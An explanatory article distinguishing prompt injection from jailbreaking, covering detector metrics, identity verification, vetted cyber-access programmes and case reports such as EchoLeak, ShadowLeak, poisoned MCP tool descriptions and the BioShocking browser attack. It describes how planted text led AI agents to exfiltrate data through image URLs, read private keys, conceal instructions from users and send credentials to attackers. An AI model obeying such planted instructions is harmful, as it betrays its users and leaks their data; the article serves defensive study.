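# Prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate problems, and why it is hard to detect that a model is being manipulated

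## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, the person using the model gets it to do something its developer trained or told it not to do, such as explaining how to manufacture a drug. In a prompt injection, a third party places text in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to steer the model away from what its user wants. Both attacks use ordinary written language, and neither requires breaking into a computer. People often confuse the two, and some security organisations use one name for both.

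Prompt injection became a practical concern when developers began building agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Agents read a lot of text written by people their users have never met. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the list if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone, and attributed the low count to security teams' efforts to fight it. That may be right, but the count could also be low because few attackers have tried yet, and practitioners' opinions cannot establish which explanation is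 correct.

### How an agent reads

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number, and continues the sequence by writing more tokens. All the text it can use at a given moment is in one such sequence, called the context window. In an assistant that handles email for a company's staff, for example, the sequence starts with the system prompt, where the application's developer explains the tools and sets rules. The user's request comes next, such as a request to summarise the morning's messages. The model then writes a call to the email tool, and the surrounding program runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the end of the sequence. The model reads the whole sequence again and writes its next step, which may be another call. After a few rounds, most of the text in the context window can come from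 people who are neither the developer nor the user.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of these applications to the model receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

The program separates the parts by putting one marker before the system prompt, another before the user's words, and others before the model's own words and the tool outputs. Each marker assigns a role to the text that follows, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is the single token 32001 (Willison, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out in August 2024 that careless software turns the characters that spell the marker into that token wherever they occur, so a stranger who types them into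 a document can forge a change of speaker. Careful software prevents this by encoding the stranger's characters as ordinary text, which takes six tokens in this case.

Correct encoding protects only the tags, though. Text correctly tagged as tool output can still be phrased as a command, and no barrier in the software stops the model from acting on it. Whether the model does so depends on its training. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the roles by priority. OpenAI first applied this method to a model in its API with GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Research that Willison describes suggests that a model's internal representation of a text's role can depend on the text's style as well as its tag.

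The mechanism can work without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a chatbot that somebody built in 2024 to answer questions from the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. Like many such systems, it searched the documents for passages related to the question and put them in the prompt with the question. When the builder asked it about the meaning of life, the closest match was a set of release notes with a sample command telling a model to play a witty gerbil, so the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

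### One sentence, two senders

Suppose the company's system prompt forbids sending files to outside addresses. The assistant then receives a one-sentence request, adapted from one of Willison's examples, to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an address outside the company.

In the first case, an employee types the sentence. If the assistant complies, perhaps after some clever rewording, the employee is the attacker and the company suffers the harm. The assistant has broken the company's rule, and only the company could object, since the employee got what he asked for. This is a mild jailbreak. The better-known kind defeats rules that the model's maker instilled in training, such as refusing to help with weapons. If the company had allowed files to be sent out, the same sentence would have been an ordinary request, and the assistant should have complied.

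In the second case, the sentence is in an email from a stranger, who is the attacker, and the employee has asked only for a summary. The assistant disregards the employee's own request and leaks a file in his name, which harms him and his employer. This would still be an attack if the company had no rule about outside addresses. The employee would object if he knew, but the text may be invisible on his screen and the summary may look normal.

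The user is therefore now the victim rather than the adversary, even though the words are the same, and this changes which defences work. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends, among other things, that people read carefully before they confirm an action such as sending an email. A confirmation box gives the victim of an injection a chance to stop it, but it is useless against a jailbreaker, who will click yes.

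### How the terms came apart

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, a language model by OpenAI, received a text to translate but followed a command inside the text instead. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the flaw "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the database language SQL. A carelessly written web program builds a database query by inserting whatever a visitor types into a template, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can delete a whole table. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

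In these first cases, the attackers typed to the model themselves, and nobody had yet made a model act against the person using it. For example, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, people addressed the bot directly and got it to post nonsense and threats, which embarrassed the startup.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described that step and called it indirect prompt injection. They observed that earlier work had assumed a malicious user was prompting the model, and they asked what happens when the prompt comes from someone else. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. For instance, they found that text on a web page could affect the chatbot in the browser's sidebar even when the human reader couldn't see it. They also listed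 ways that planted text can reach the model. An attacker can leave it in a public place where a search might retrieve it, email it to the victim, or hide it in a passage that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. A short planted text can also instruct the model to fetch a longer one.

That last route makes it hard to tell the two attacks apart by looking at the role tags. The user pastes the text, so it arrives under the user's role, but a stranger wrote it and the user is the victim. The text's role doesn't match its provenance (who wrote it and how it reached the model), although the two usually agree.

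By 2024 many people were saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and in March Willison (2024) published a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defined prompt injection as an attack on an application that concatenates, or joins, trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Without that joining, there is no injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison thought the distinction mattered because the stakes differ. He thought a jailbreak usually led to nothing worse than an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can reach. His low estimate of the harm from jailbreaks applied to the models of early 2024 and has held up less well than his other argument, which concerns products sold to detect attacks. A filter trained on jailbreaks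 learns to catch people trying to coax a model into giving them napalm recipes. It may well miss a polite request to forward the sales figures, because the request contains nothing that a safety filter would look for.

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the teaching site Learn Prompting and the attack competition HackAPrompt, publicly changed his mind the same year. He had considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until a discussion with Goodside, Willison and Greshake persuaded him otherwise. He says he found no agreed definitions when he wrote his paper on the competition. His *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (Learn Prompting, 2024) defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions in a prompt with untrusted user input, and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms when there are no developer instructions to override. This definition of injection still has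 a user as the attacker, so he moved towards Willison's distinction rather than the one Greshake and colleagues drew.

### The dispute over names

Writers still disagree about how to classify these attacks. Some sort them by whether they defeat the developer's prompt or the model's safety training, and others by who is attacking whom.

OWASP uses the term "prompt injection" most broadly. Its 2026 definition, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, covers any input, from a legitimate user or a malicious actor, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. SC Media, describing the 2025 edition, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to ignore its guardrails. On that reading, jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection.

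MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats jailbreaking as a technique of its own. The entry includes jailbreaks that involve no prompt, in which someone with access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) edits them to remove the model's refusals. Jailbreaking still overlaps with prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers direct and indirect forms, and the direct form includes a user prompting a model to produce harmful content, which most people would call a jailbreak. The indirect form, as MITRE's *Indirect* defines it, arrives through a separate data channel and may target "an unwitting user of the system".

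Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead places jailbreaks and direct prompt injections within a broader class, direct prompting attacks, which are carried out by the main user of a system. A jailbreak aims to circumvent restrictions on the model's output. In a direct prompt injection, the user's instructions follow more trusted ones, such as a system prompt, and work against them. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and NIST adds that the main user is often the person harmed. NIST's use of these terms is not entirely consistent, since the chapter on defences uses "direct prompt injection" for more or less the whole class of direct prompting attacks, including jailbreaks.

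AI companies also disagree about what "prompt injection" means. OpenAI uses the term only for cases in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. Anthropic's October 2024 notes on two Claude models, which Willison quotes, attributed it to "a malicious user".

Each usage has advantages. To a team defending an application, the customer and the stranger are both outsiders who send text through the same channel. OWASP's main advice, to assume that the model's instruction boundary will fail and to limit what the model can do when it does, applies to both. Willison's test makes clear that the fault lies in the way developers assemble prompts. But many chat products now state some of their safety rules in a system prompt, so the test oddly counts a user who talks his way past those rules as an injector, like the thief with the email. Sorting by attacker separates the two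 and shows whose wishes a defence is meant to protect, but it requires knowing who wrote the text, which is hard to tell from the context window.

That drawback is acceptable when the question is whether someone is manipulating a model against its user. Below, a *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it not to do. A *prompt injection* is third-party text, in material the model reads, that steers the model away from what its user wants. Many papers call this indirect prompt injection. *Direct injection* appears below only where other people use the term. They mean a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which overlaps heavily with jailbreaking.

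An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Suppose the stranger's email asks for a password file, and the model's training makes it refuse to send passwords to anyone. The stranger can wrap the request in the kind of role-play that jailbreakers use, and a filter built for jailbreaks then has some chance of catching the email. Willison notes that injection can be used to jailbreak a model, and that jailbreaking techniques can defeat defences against injection. An injection with no jailbreak in it is harder to detect, because forwarding a file is a routine task for an email assistant.

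### How researchers score detectors and attacks

A detector is a program or model that labels an input, an internal state or a series of actions as attacked or clean. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose a detector scores nine emails. Four contain an injection and get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are clean and get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacked emails, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the detector catches only two of the four attacks. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four but also flags two of the five clean emails.

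The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here. The attacked emails that scored 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five clean ones, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The attacked email scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

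A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare in most mailboxes. If the same detector, with the threshold at 0.5, screens 10,000 emails of which 40 carry an injection, it catches 30 of the 40. It also flags 20% of the 9,960 clean emails, which is 1,992 false alarms, so about one alarm in 67 is real. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is therefore often a better measure of a detector's usefulness than the AUROC.

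The attack success rate measures how often attacks work, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. Suppose an attacker tries five wordings against each of four tasks, for twenty attempts in all. Four attempts succeed, two on one task and one each on two others. The success rate per attempt is 20%, but the success rate per task is 75%, because at least one attempt worked on three of the four tasks. The second number matters more to an attacker who can send as many emails as he likes.

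Whether the attacker has studied the defence also matters a great deal. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to get past a particular defence. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve co-authors tried such attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Willison reproduces their results. A filter called PIGuard held up best against their automated attacks, yet the attack success rate against it rose from 0% with a fixed set of attacks to 71% with adaptive ones.

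## Why verifying the user does not show whether the model is being manipulated

A company can restrict its email assistant to employees by requiring a password and a security key, and it can use staff records to link each account to a person. The company then knows who is signed in, but it doesn't know who is steering the model, because that can change with every piece of text the model reads. For example, an employee who signs in at nine may be the only person steering the assistant until ten, when it opens an email from a stranger and follows the instructions in it.

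The login check runs in ordinary software outside the model, and its result usually stays valid for hours or months. To find out who is controlling the model, a checker would have to know which text in the context window caused the model's next action, and who wrote that text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines two separate functions for this, one that identifies the inputs whose instructions the agent followed and one that traces where each input came from. It calls them oracles because they describe what an ideal checker would know, and perfect versions may not exist. A login supplies only the source of messages that arrive through the user's own account, which is a small part of this information.

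*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls authentication "necessary but insufficient" and uses two graphs to explain why. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them, such as an employee giving an assistant access to email. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox belongs to both graphs, because the assistant needs authority to open it and it contains messages from strangers. Verifying the employee confirms who the authority in the delegation graph comes from. In the provenance graph, it confirms the source of the employee's own messages but not who wrote the emails in the inbox.

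### Four cases

Suppose a verified employee asks an assistant to summarize the morning's messages, all of which are harmless. In this case, nobody is manipulating the assistant. The same employee could instead try a jailbreak. The company could then use his login to identify who was responsible, but not to detect the attempt.

Suppose one of the messages is the stranger's email about the sales figures, and the assistant obeys it. Every identity check still passes, because the employee is who he claims to be and has asked for nothing improper. Judging by attackers' incentives rather than a count of victims, he is the typical victim of a prompt injection. An attacker gains whatever access the hijacked account has, and companies give verified staff more access than they give anonymous visitors.

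An anonymous visitor who asks a shop's chatbot about returns may be harmless, and the shop doesn't need her name. If she uses a browser agent without signing in, and the agent reads a page with planted text, the model can be misled as badly as the employee's assistant was. But it has no mailbox or saved payment card to misuse, so the likely harm is a false answer or a bad link. OpenAI advises people who research a holiday with its Atlas browser to use the agent in logged-out mode if the task doesn't require signing in.

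In all four cases, whether a third party is manipulating the model depends on the material the model reads. The user's identity mostly affects how much damage the manipulation can do, so an operator that relaxed its monitoring for verified accounts would be relaxing it where an injection could do the most harm.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers named this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing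 file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Knowing who the user was would not have prevented this, because the operating system relied on the compiler's permission. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command that let a program switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have one to give.

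The email assistant is a deputy of the same kind. It holds the employee's authority over his mailbox, and a stranger without that authority gets the assistant to use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, defines the threat with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." At Tymshare, the user tricked the deputy and the company lost its records, whereas in a prompt injection the user lends the authority and suffers from its misuse.

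Capabilities also help less here. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data, points out that the classic confusion is about which principal (the person or organisation whose authority is being used) the deputy is serving. With a language model, the confusion is about what the principal intended. Tymshare's user had no right to the billing file, so a better system could have refused him. But the employee does have the right to email the sales figures, so a capability for sending them would be valid, and the only problem is that he didn't want them sent.

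David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that programmers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact with a model, which has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applying the rule requires knowing who wrote the text, which the user's login doesn't show.

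### Where checking the person helps

Checking identity is much more useful when the person typing may be the attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user might want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them, and the wording of such a "dual-use" request often doesn't show which. The same ambiguity affects classifiers for harmful content. To address this, OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 that verifies users and refuses fewer cybersecurity requests from those who pass. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with access depending on who uses the models and how.

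In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them suppliers of power, water, healthcare or widely used software, and each had to meet its security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

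OpenAI and Anthropic now also run application programmes. The tiers below follow OpenAI's description of its programme, now named Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks or requires | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: identity, age, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals from some general models for defensive work such as malware analysis |
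| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals from more of the general ones, for authorised attack testing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business details for organisations, a description of the work, account security | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of reported flaws |
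| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a real testing team or firm; the organisation attests to background checks | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

These checks can greatly change a model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore made little difference on these requests,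 and the large increase came from giving Red customers a model with different training. The test measured how often the models complied, so it could not measure how well OpenAI had chosen the customers.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted model and the public Claude Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards on the public version that intervene in some tasks. Vetted users therefore get fewer safeguards, but some limits apply to everyone. For example, Anthropic forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved customers.

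OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explains that the model was also trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI describes this adjustment alongside the model's resistance to jailbreaks, and reports its resistance to prompt injection separately, with its behaviour in browsers and workplaces. The separation makes sense because a user's record can help predict what they will ask for, but not what the next web page their agent opens will contain.

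### Stolen accounts and insiders

A company vets a person, but its model receives requests from an account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two controls that tie the account to the person. When someone applies, OpenAI checks a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the device, to connect a real person to the account. At later logins, a physical key protects the account, because a thief can't copy the secret stored on it the way he could copy a password. Individuals have had to use such a key since October 2026 to keep their access. If they remove their last key, OpenAI suspends their access and makes them verify their identity again.

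A hardware key makes an account harder to steal, but it can't stop the owner from misusing the account or letting a friend use it. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Under its terms, customers are responsible for everything done with the approved credentials, must not share them with outsiders, and must immediately report suspected unauthorised use. These terms give customers a reason to be careful, but OpenAI can't tell from them which requests come from a thief.

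The checks can also fail because of a technical fault on the company's side. After OpenAI corrected one such fault in its verification process, it withdrew Blue access from some individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was bound to happen because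 thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. This is a single incident known mainly from press reports, but it illustrates a general weakness in vetting organisations, because the company doing the vetting depends on them to vet their own people.

Even perfect verification of users would not prevent prompt injection, and the reduced refusals given to verified users could make an injection more dangerous. A vetted researcher's agent routinely reads malware, unfamiliar code and suspicious websites, much of it written by hostile authors. If planted text asks the agent to attack a system, the model is less likely to refuse than it would be for an ordinary user, because the company has relaxed refusals for that account. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to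 specify which systems the agent may touch, limits that apply whether the user or an attacker is directing the agent.

Anthropic has also tried to depend less on vetting every user. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. Customers can't prompt the model directly, so they have little opportunity to jailbreak it. But someone else may have written the code the model scans, and an attacker could plant instructions in it. Anthropic's own scanning product requires a human to approve every patch, which gives the customer a chance to catch a bad one.

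### Signing every text

Checking who wrote each text, rather than who the user is, would stop some attacks. Authors could attach a digital signature, a code computed from the text with a secret key, which other people can verify without knowing the key. The program around the model would verify each signature and label the text with its author's name. An outsider could no longer pass off an email as the finance director's, and the program could restrict which tools the assistant can use while reading text from unknown people.

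A valid signature shows who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not who originally wrote it. Suppose a colleague forwards a supplier's message and adds a note asking the employee to deal with it. Her signature is genuine and covers the whole email, including a paragraph by someone who broke into the supplier's account. A careful mail program could preserve the supplier's signature on the forwarded part, but that signature would also be genuine because the intruder was using the supplier's account. If the colleague's assistant summarises the message instead, the summary is new text under her name that may include the intruder's instructions. Siu and colleagues' framework allows for such mixtures, since an input can originate from several sources and the agent's own earlier output counts as an input.

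Users also sometimes want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Siu and colleagues use the example of a cooking assistant whose user asks it to find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients. They class recipe blogs as unauthenticated sources, but a recipe consists of instructions, so a rule against acting on strangers' text would stop the assistant from ordering the ingredients. For this reason, they count something as an indirect prompt injection only if the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't fit the user's task.

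A signature can help establish whether a source is authorised, but not whether an action fits the task. For example, a user might ask for a healthy dinner, and the model might find a recipe that calls for a £60 bottle of olive oil on which the blogger earns a commission. A signature might confirm who wrote the page, but whether buying the oil serves the request depends on what the user would have wanted, which the signature doesn't show.

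Another proposal is to sign the permissions as well as the texts. *Delegation Without Trust* requires a cryptographic record that traces the authority for every step back to a human who granted it. Such a record would expose an agent that used authority nobody had given it. In the case of the leaked sales figures, though, the record would lead back to the employee, who did give the assistant access to his mailbox. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to consult both of their graphs before each tool call, to check whether the employee granted the authority and whether the content that prompted the call is allowed to invoke it. They base their proposal on a review of 89 sources and do not test how many attacks it would stop.

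### Claims of identity inside a text

People also state their identity in the text itself. A user can type "I am the administrator", and a stranger can put the same sentence in a web page. The model receives the same tokens whether the claim is true or false, so the sentence by itself is no evidence of who wrote it. If the surrounding program has verified the administrator's login, it can record this in the system prompt, which makes the typed claim unnecessary.

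A jailbreaker may tell a model that he is a professional penetration tester. The vetted-access programmes handle such claims outside the conversation. Under Daybreak, a penetration tester gets fewer refusals only after OpenAI has approved the account and someone has turned on the access in the product's settings or the request's technical parameters. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it prohibits requests with a stated malicious purpose at every tier. Taking those statements at face value is reasonable, because users have little to gain by falsely claiming bad intent.

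Claims become harder to judge when agents pass them to one another. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes systems in which one agent retrieves information, another analyses it and a third carries out actions. An agent may accept another's instructions or summaries without verifying their authority. Suppose an attacker plants a web page stating that the administrator has approved a payment, and the agent that reads it includes the claim in its report. The payment agent then receives the approval from a familiar agent, over a connection that may be properly authenticated, with no sign that the claim came from an outsider's web page. To check the approval, the payment program has to look for it in a record that the agents cannot write to.

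## Case reports: how tools, memory and multi-step pipelines let strangers' text in

An AI office assistant can take in outsiders' text at several points in one task. Suppose an employee asks it to deal with a supplier's email about a delayed order. The assistant reads the email, opens a tracking link in it, looks up the order in the company's database, saves a note in a shared folder and sends a reply.

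### One task, step by step

| Step | Outsiders who can supply text | Damage a misled assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Anyone who knows the address | Search the mailbox for private messages |
| Open the link | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment there | Leak data through the web address, buy something, submit a form |
| Query the database | Customers and suppliers who fill in fields such as delivery notes | Fetch unrelated records, or alter and delete them if it has permission |
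| Save the note | Usually nobody, unless the folder holds outsiders' documents | Overwrite a file, or store a falsehood for later readers |
| Send the reply | Nobody | Send data or false statements in the employee's name |

Outsiders' text enters mostly through the first three steps, but it can do damage at any of the five, sometimes several steps after it enters. For example, an instruction in the supplier's email may have no effect until the assistant writes its reply.

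Opening a link sends information to the site's owner. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the owner can see every address that visitors request. If a misled assistant adds a customer's phone number to an address and opens it, the owner gets the number, even if no such page exists. A company that stopped its assistant from sending email could still lose data this way.

Some text is in the context window before the task begins. The surrounding program inserts a description of each tool so that the model can call it, and may add notes from earlier conversations or instructions from a project's files. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can plant instructions in an agent's tools as well as its data, and that an attack may work even if the user types nothing. For example, an assistant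 that sorts mail as it arrives reads a stranger's email without a prompt from the user.

### How text loses its origin

Longer tasks are riskier partly because the agent reads more. If one item in a thousand contained an injection, an agent that read five items a day would encounter one on about 0.5% of days, and an agent that read 200 a day would encounter one on about 18% of days.

Each step also passes its output to the next. Suppose the supplier's email is fake and says that faulty goods should now go to a different warehouse. When the assistant reads the email, the sender's name is at the top and the text is tagged as tool output. The assistant then repeats the new address in a summary, which is tagged as the assistant's own words. It copies the summary into the note, which is stored as a company file. A month later, another assistant finds the note while arranging a return and ships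 the goods to the attacker.

The software in this example correctly recorded who wrote each text, since the assistant did write the summary and the note. But it recorded only the latest writer, and the second assistant also needed a record of where the address came from. The same problem occurs when agents send messages to one another, as when one agent passed on the payment approval it had picked up from a web page.

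Models seem to obey injections more often when they lose even minor clues about a text's origin. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from live websites and tested them on 13 models, which were asked to summarise web pages supplied in four formats. Models obeyed the injection in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials when the format preserved the page's structure, which can show, for example, that a passage sits in a hidden comment. With plain text, the rate reached 8% among smaller models. The structure showed only where the text was on the page, not who wrote it, so a reliable record of authorship might help more.

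Rewriting can also remove an attack by accident. If the first assistant had left the warehouse address out of its summary, the second would not have received it.

### A received email: EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract a company's internal data by sending an email to one of its employees. The employee only had to be a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a person's mail and files. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

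Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot a question about work and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer. The program that displays the answer automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

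Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. He only has to use Copilot as he normally would.

Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the program could load images. The attack got past all three. The classifier missed the email because the text was worded as an ordinary request to the recipient. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

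Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the attack in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. That is fair in that the product was real and widely used, but Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used the attack against a customer.

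Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Invisible text in an email led the agent to collect private data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the leak might not show up in the user's browser or in the employer's security logs. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

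### Poisoned tools and project files

Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to an agent. Whoever writes the server also writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how a dishonest author could exploit this with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra field.

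The coding assistant Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed only a simplified version, so a user who thought he was approving an addition would have handed over the key. Invariant Labs also showed that a malicious server's descriptions can change how an agent uses another, honest server's tools. This can happen even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, because reading its description is enough. A server's author can also rewrite a description after the user has approved the tool, so checking it only at installation gives limited protection.

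Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers it reviewed. Attackers might be able to misuse these servers, but the figure does not measure how many contain planted instructions.

Coding agents also read a project's instruction files. Claude Code, for example, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and treats it as guidance. Check Point Research describes an attacker who used an AI agent to breach Mexican government agencies. He pasted hacking instructions into his own CLAUDE.md once, and every later session started with them. This was a jailbreak because the file was in his own project, but slipping a hostile file into another developer's project would have been an injection.

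Some attacks through project files work without persuading the model. Check Point Research found a flaw in Claude Code that let a hidden setting run an attacker's command as soon as the program opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. A perfect detector of manipulative text would have missed this attack, because the attack could work without the model reading anything. Another flaw let an attacker redirect a developer's session through a hostile server and capture access keys. Both flaws now have patches.

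### A web page: browser agents

Browser agents are especially exposed because they read web pages while signed in to the user's accounts. In June 2026, the security company LayerX demonstrated an attack it named BioShocking on six of them, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that a malicious web page presented the agent with a game. As the game's next step, the agent opened a link to the user's private code repository at work, copied login credentials from it and sent them to the attacker.

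All six agents did this, and none flagged it as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real credentials. BioShocking is an injection that relies on a fictional setting, as many jailbreaks do.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of the other three products didn't reply. The companies may see the matter differently.

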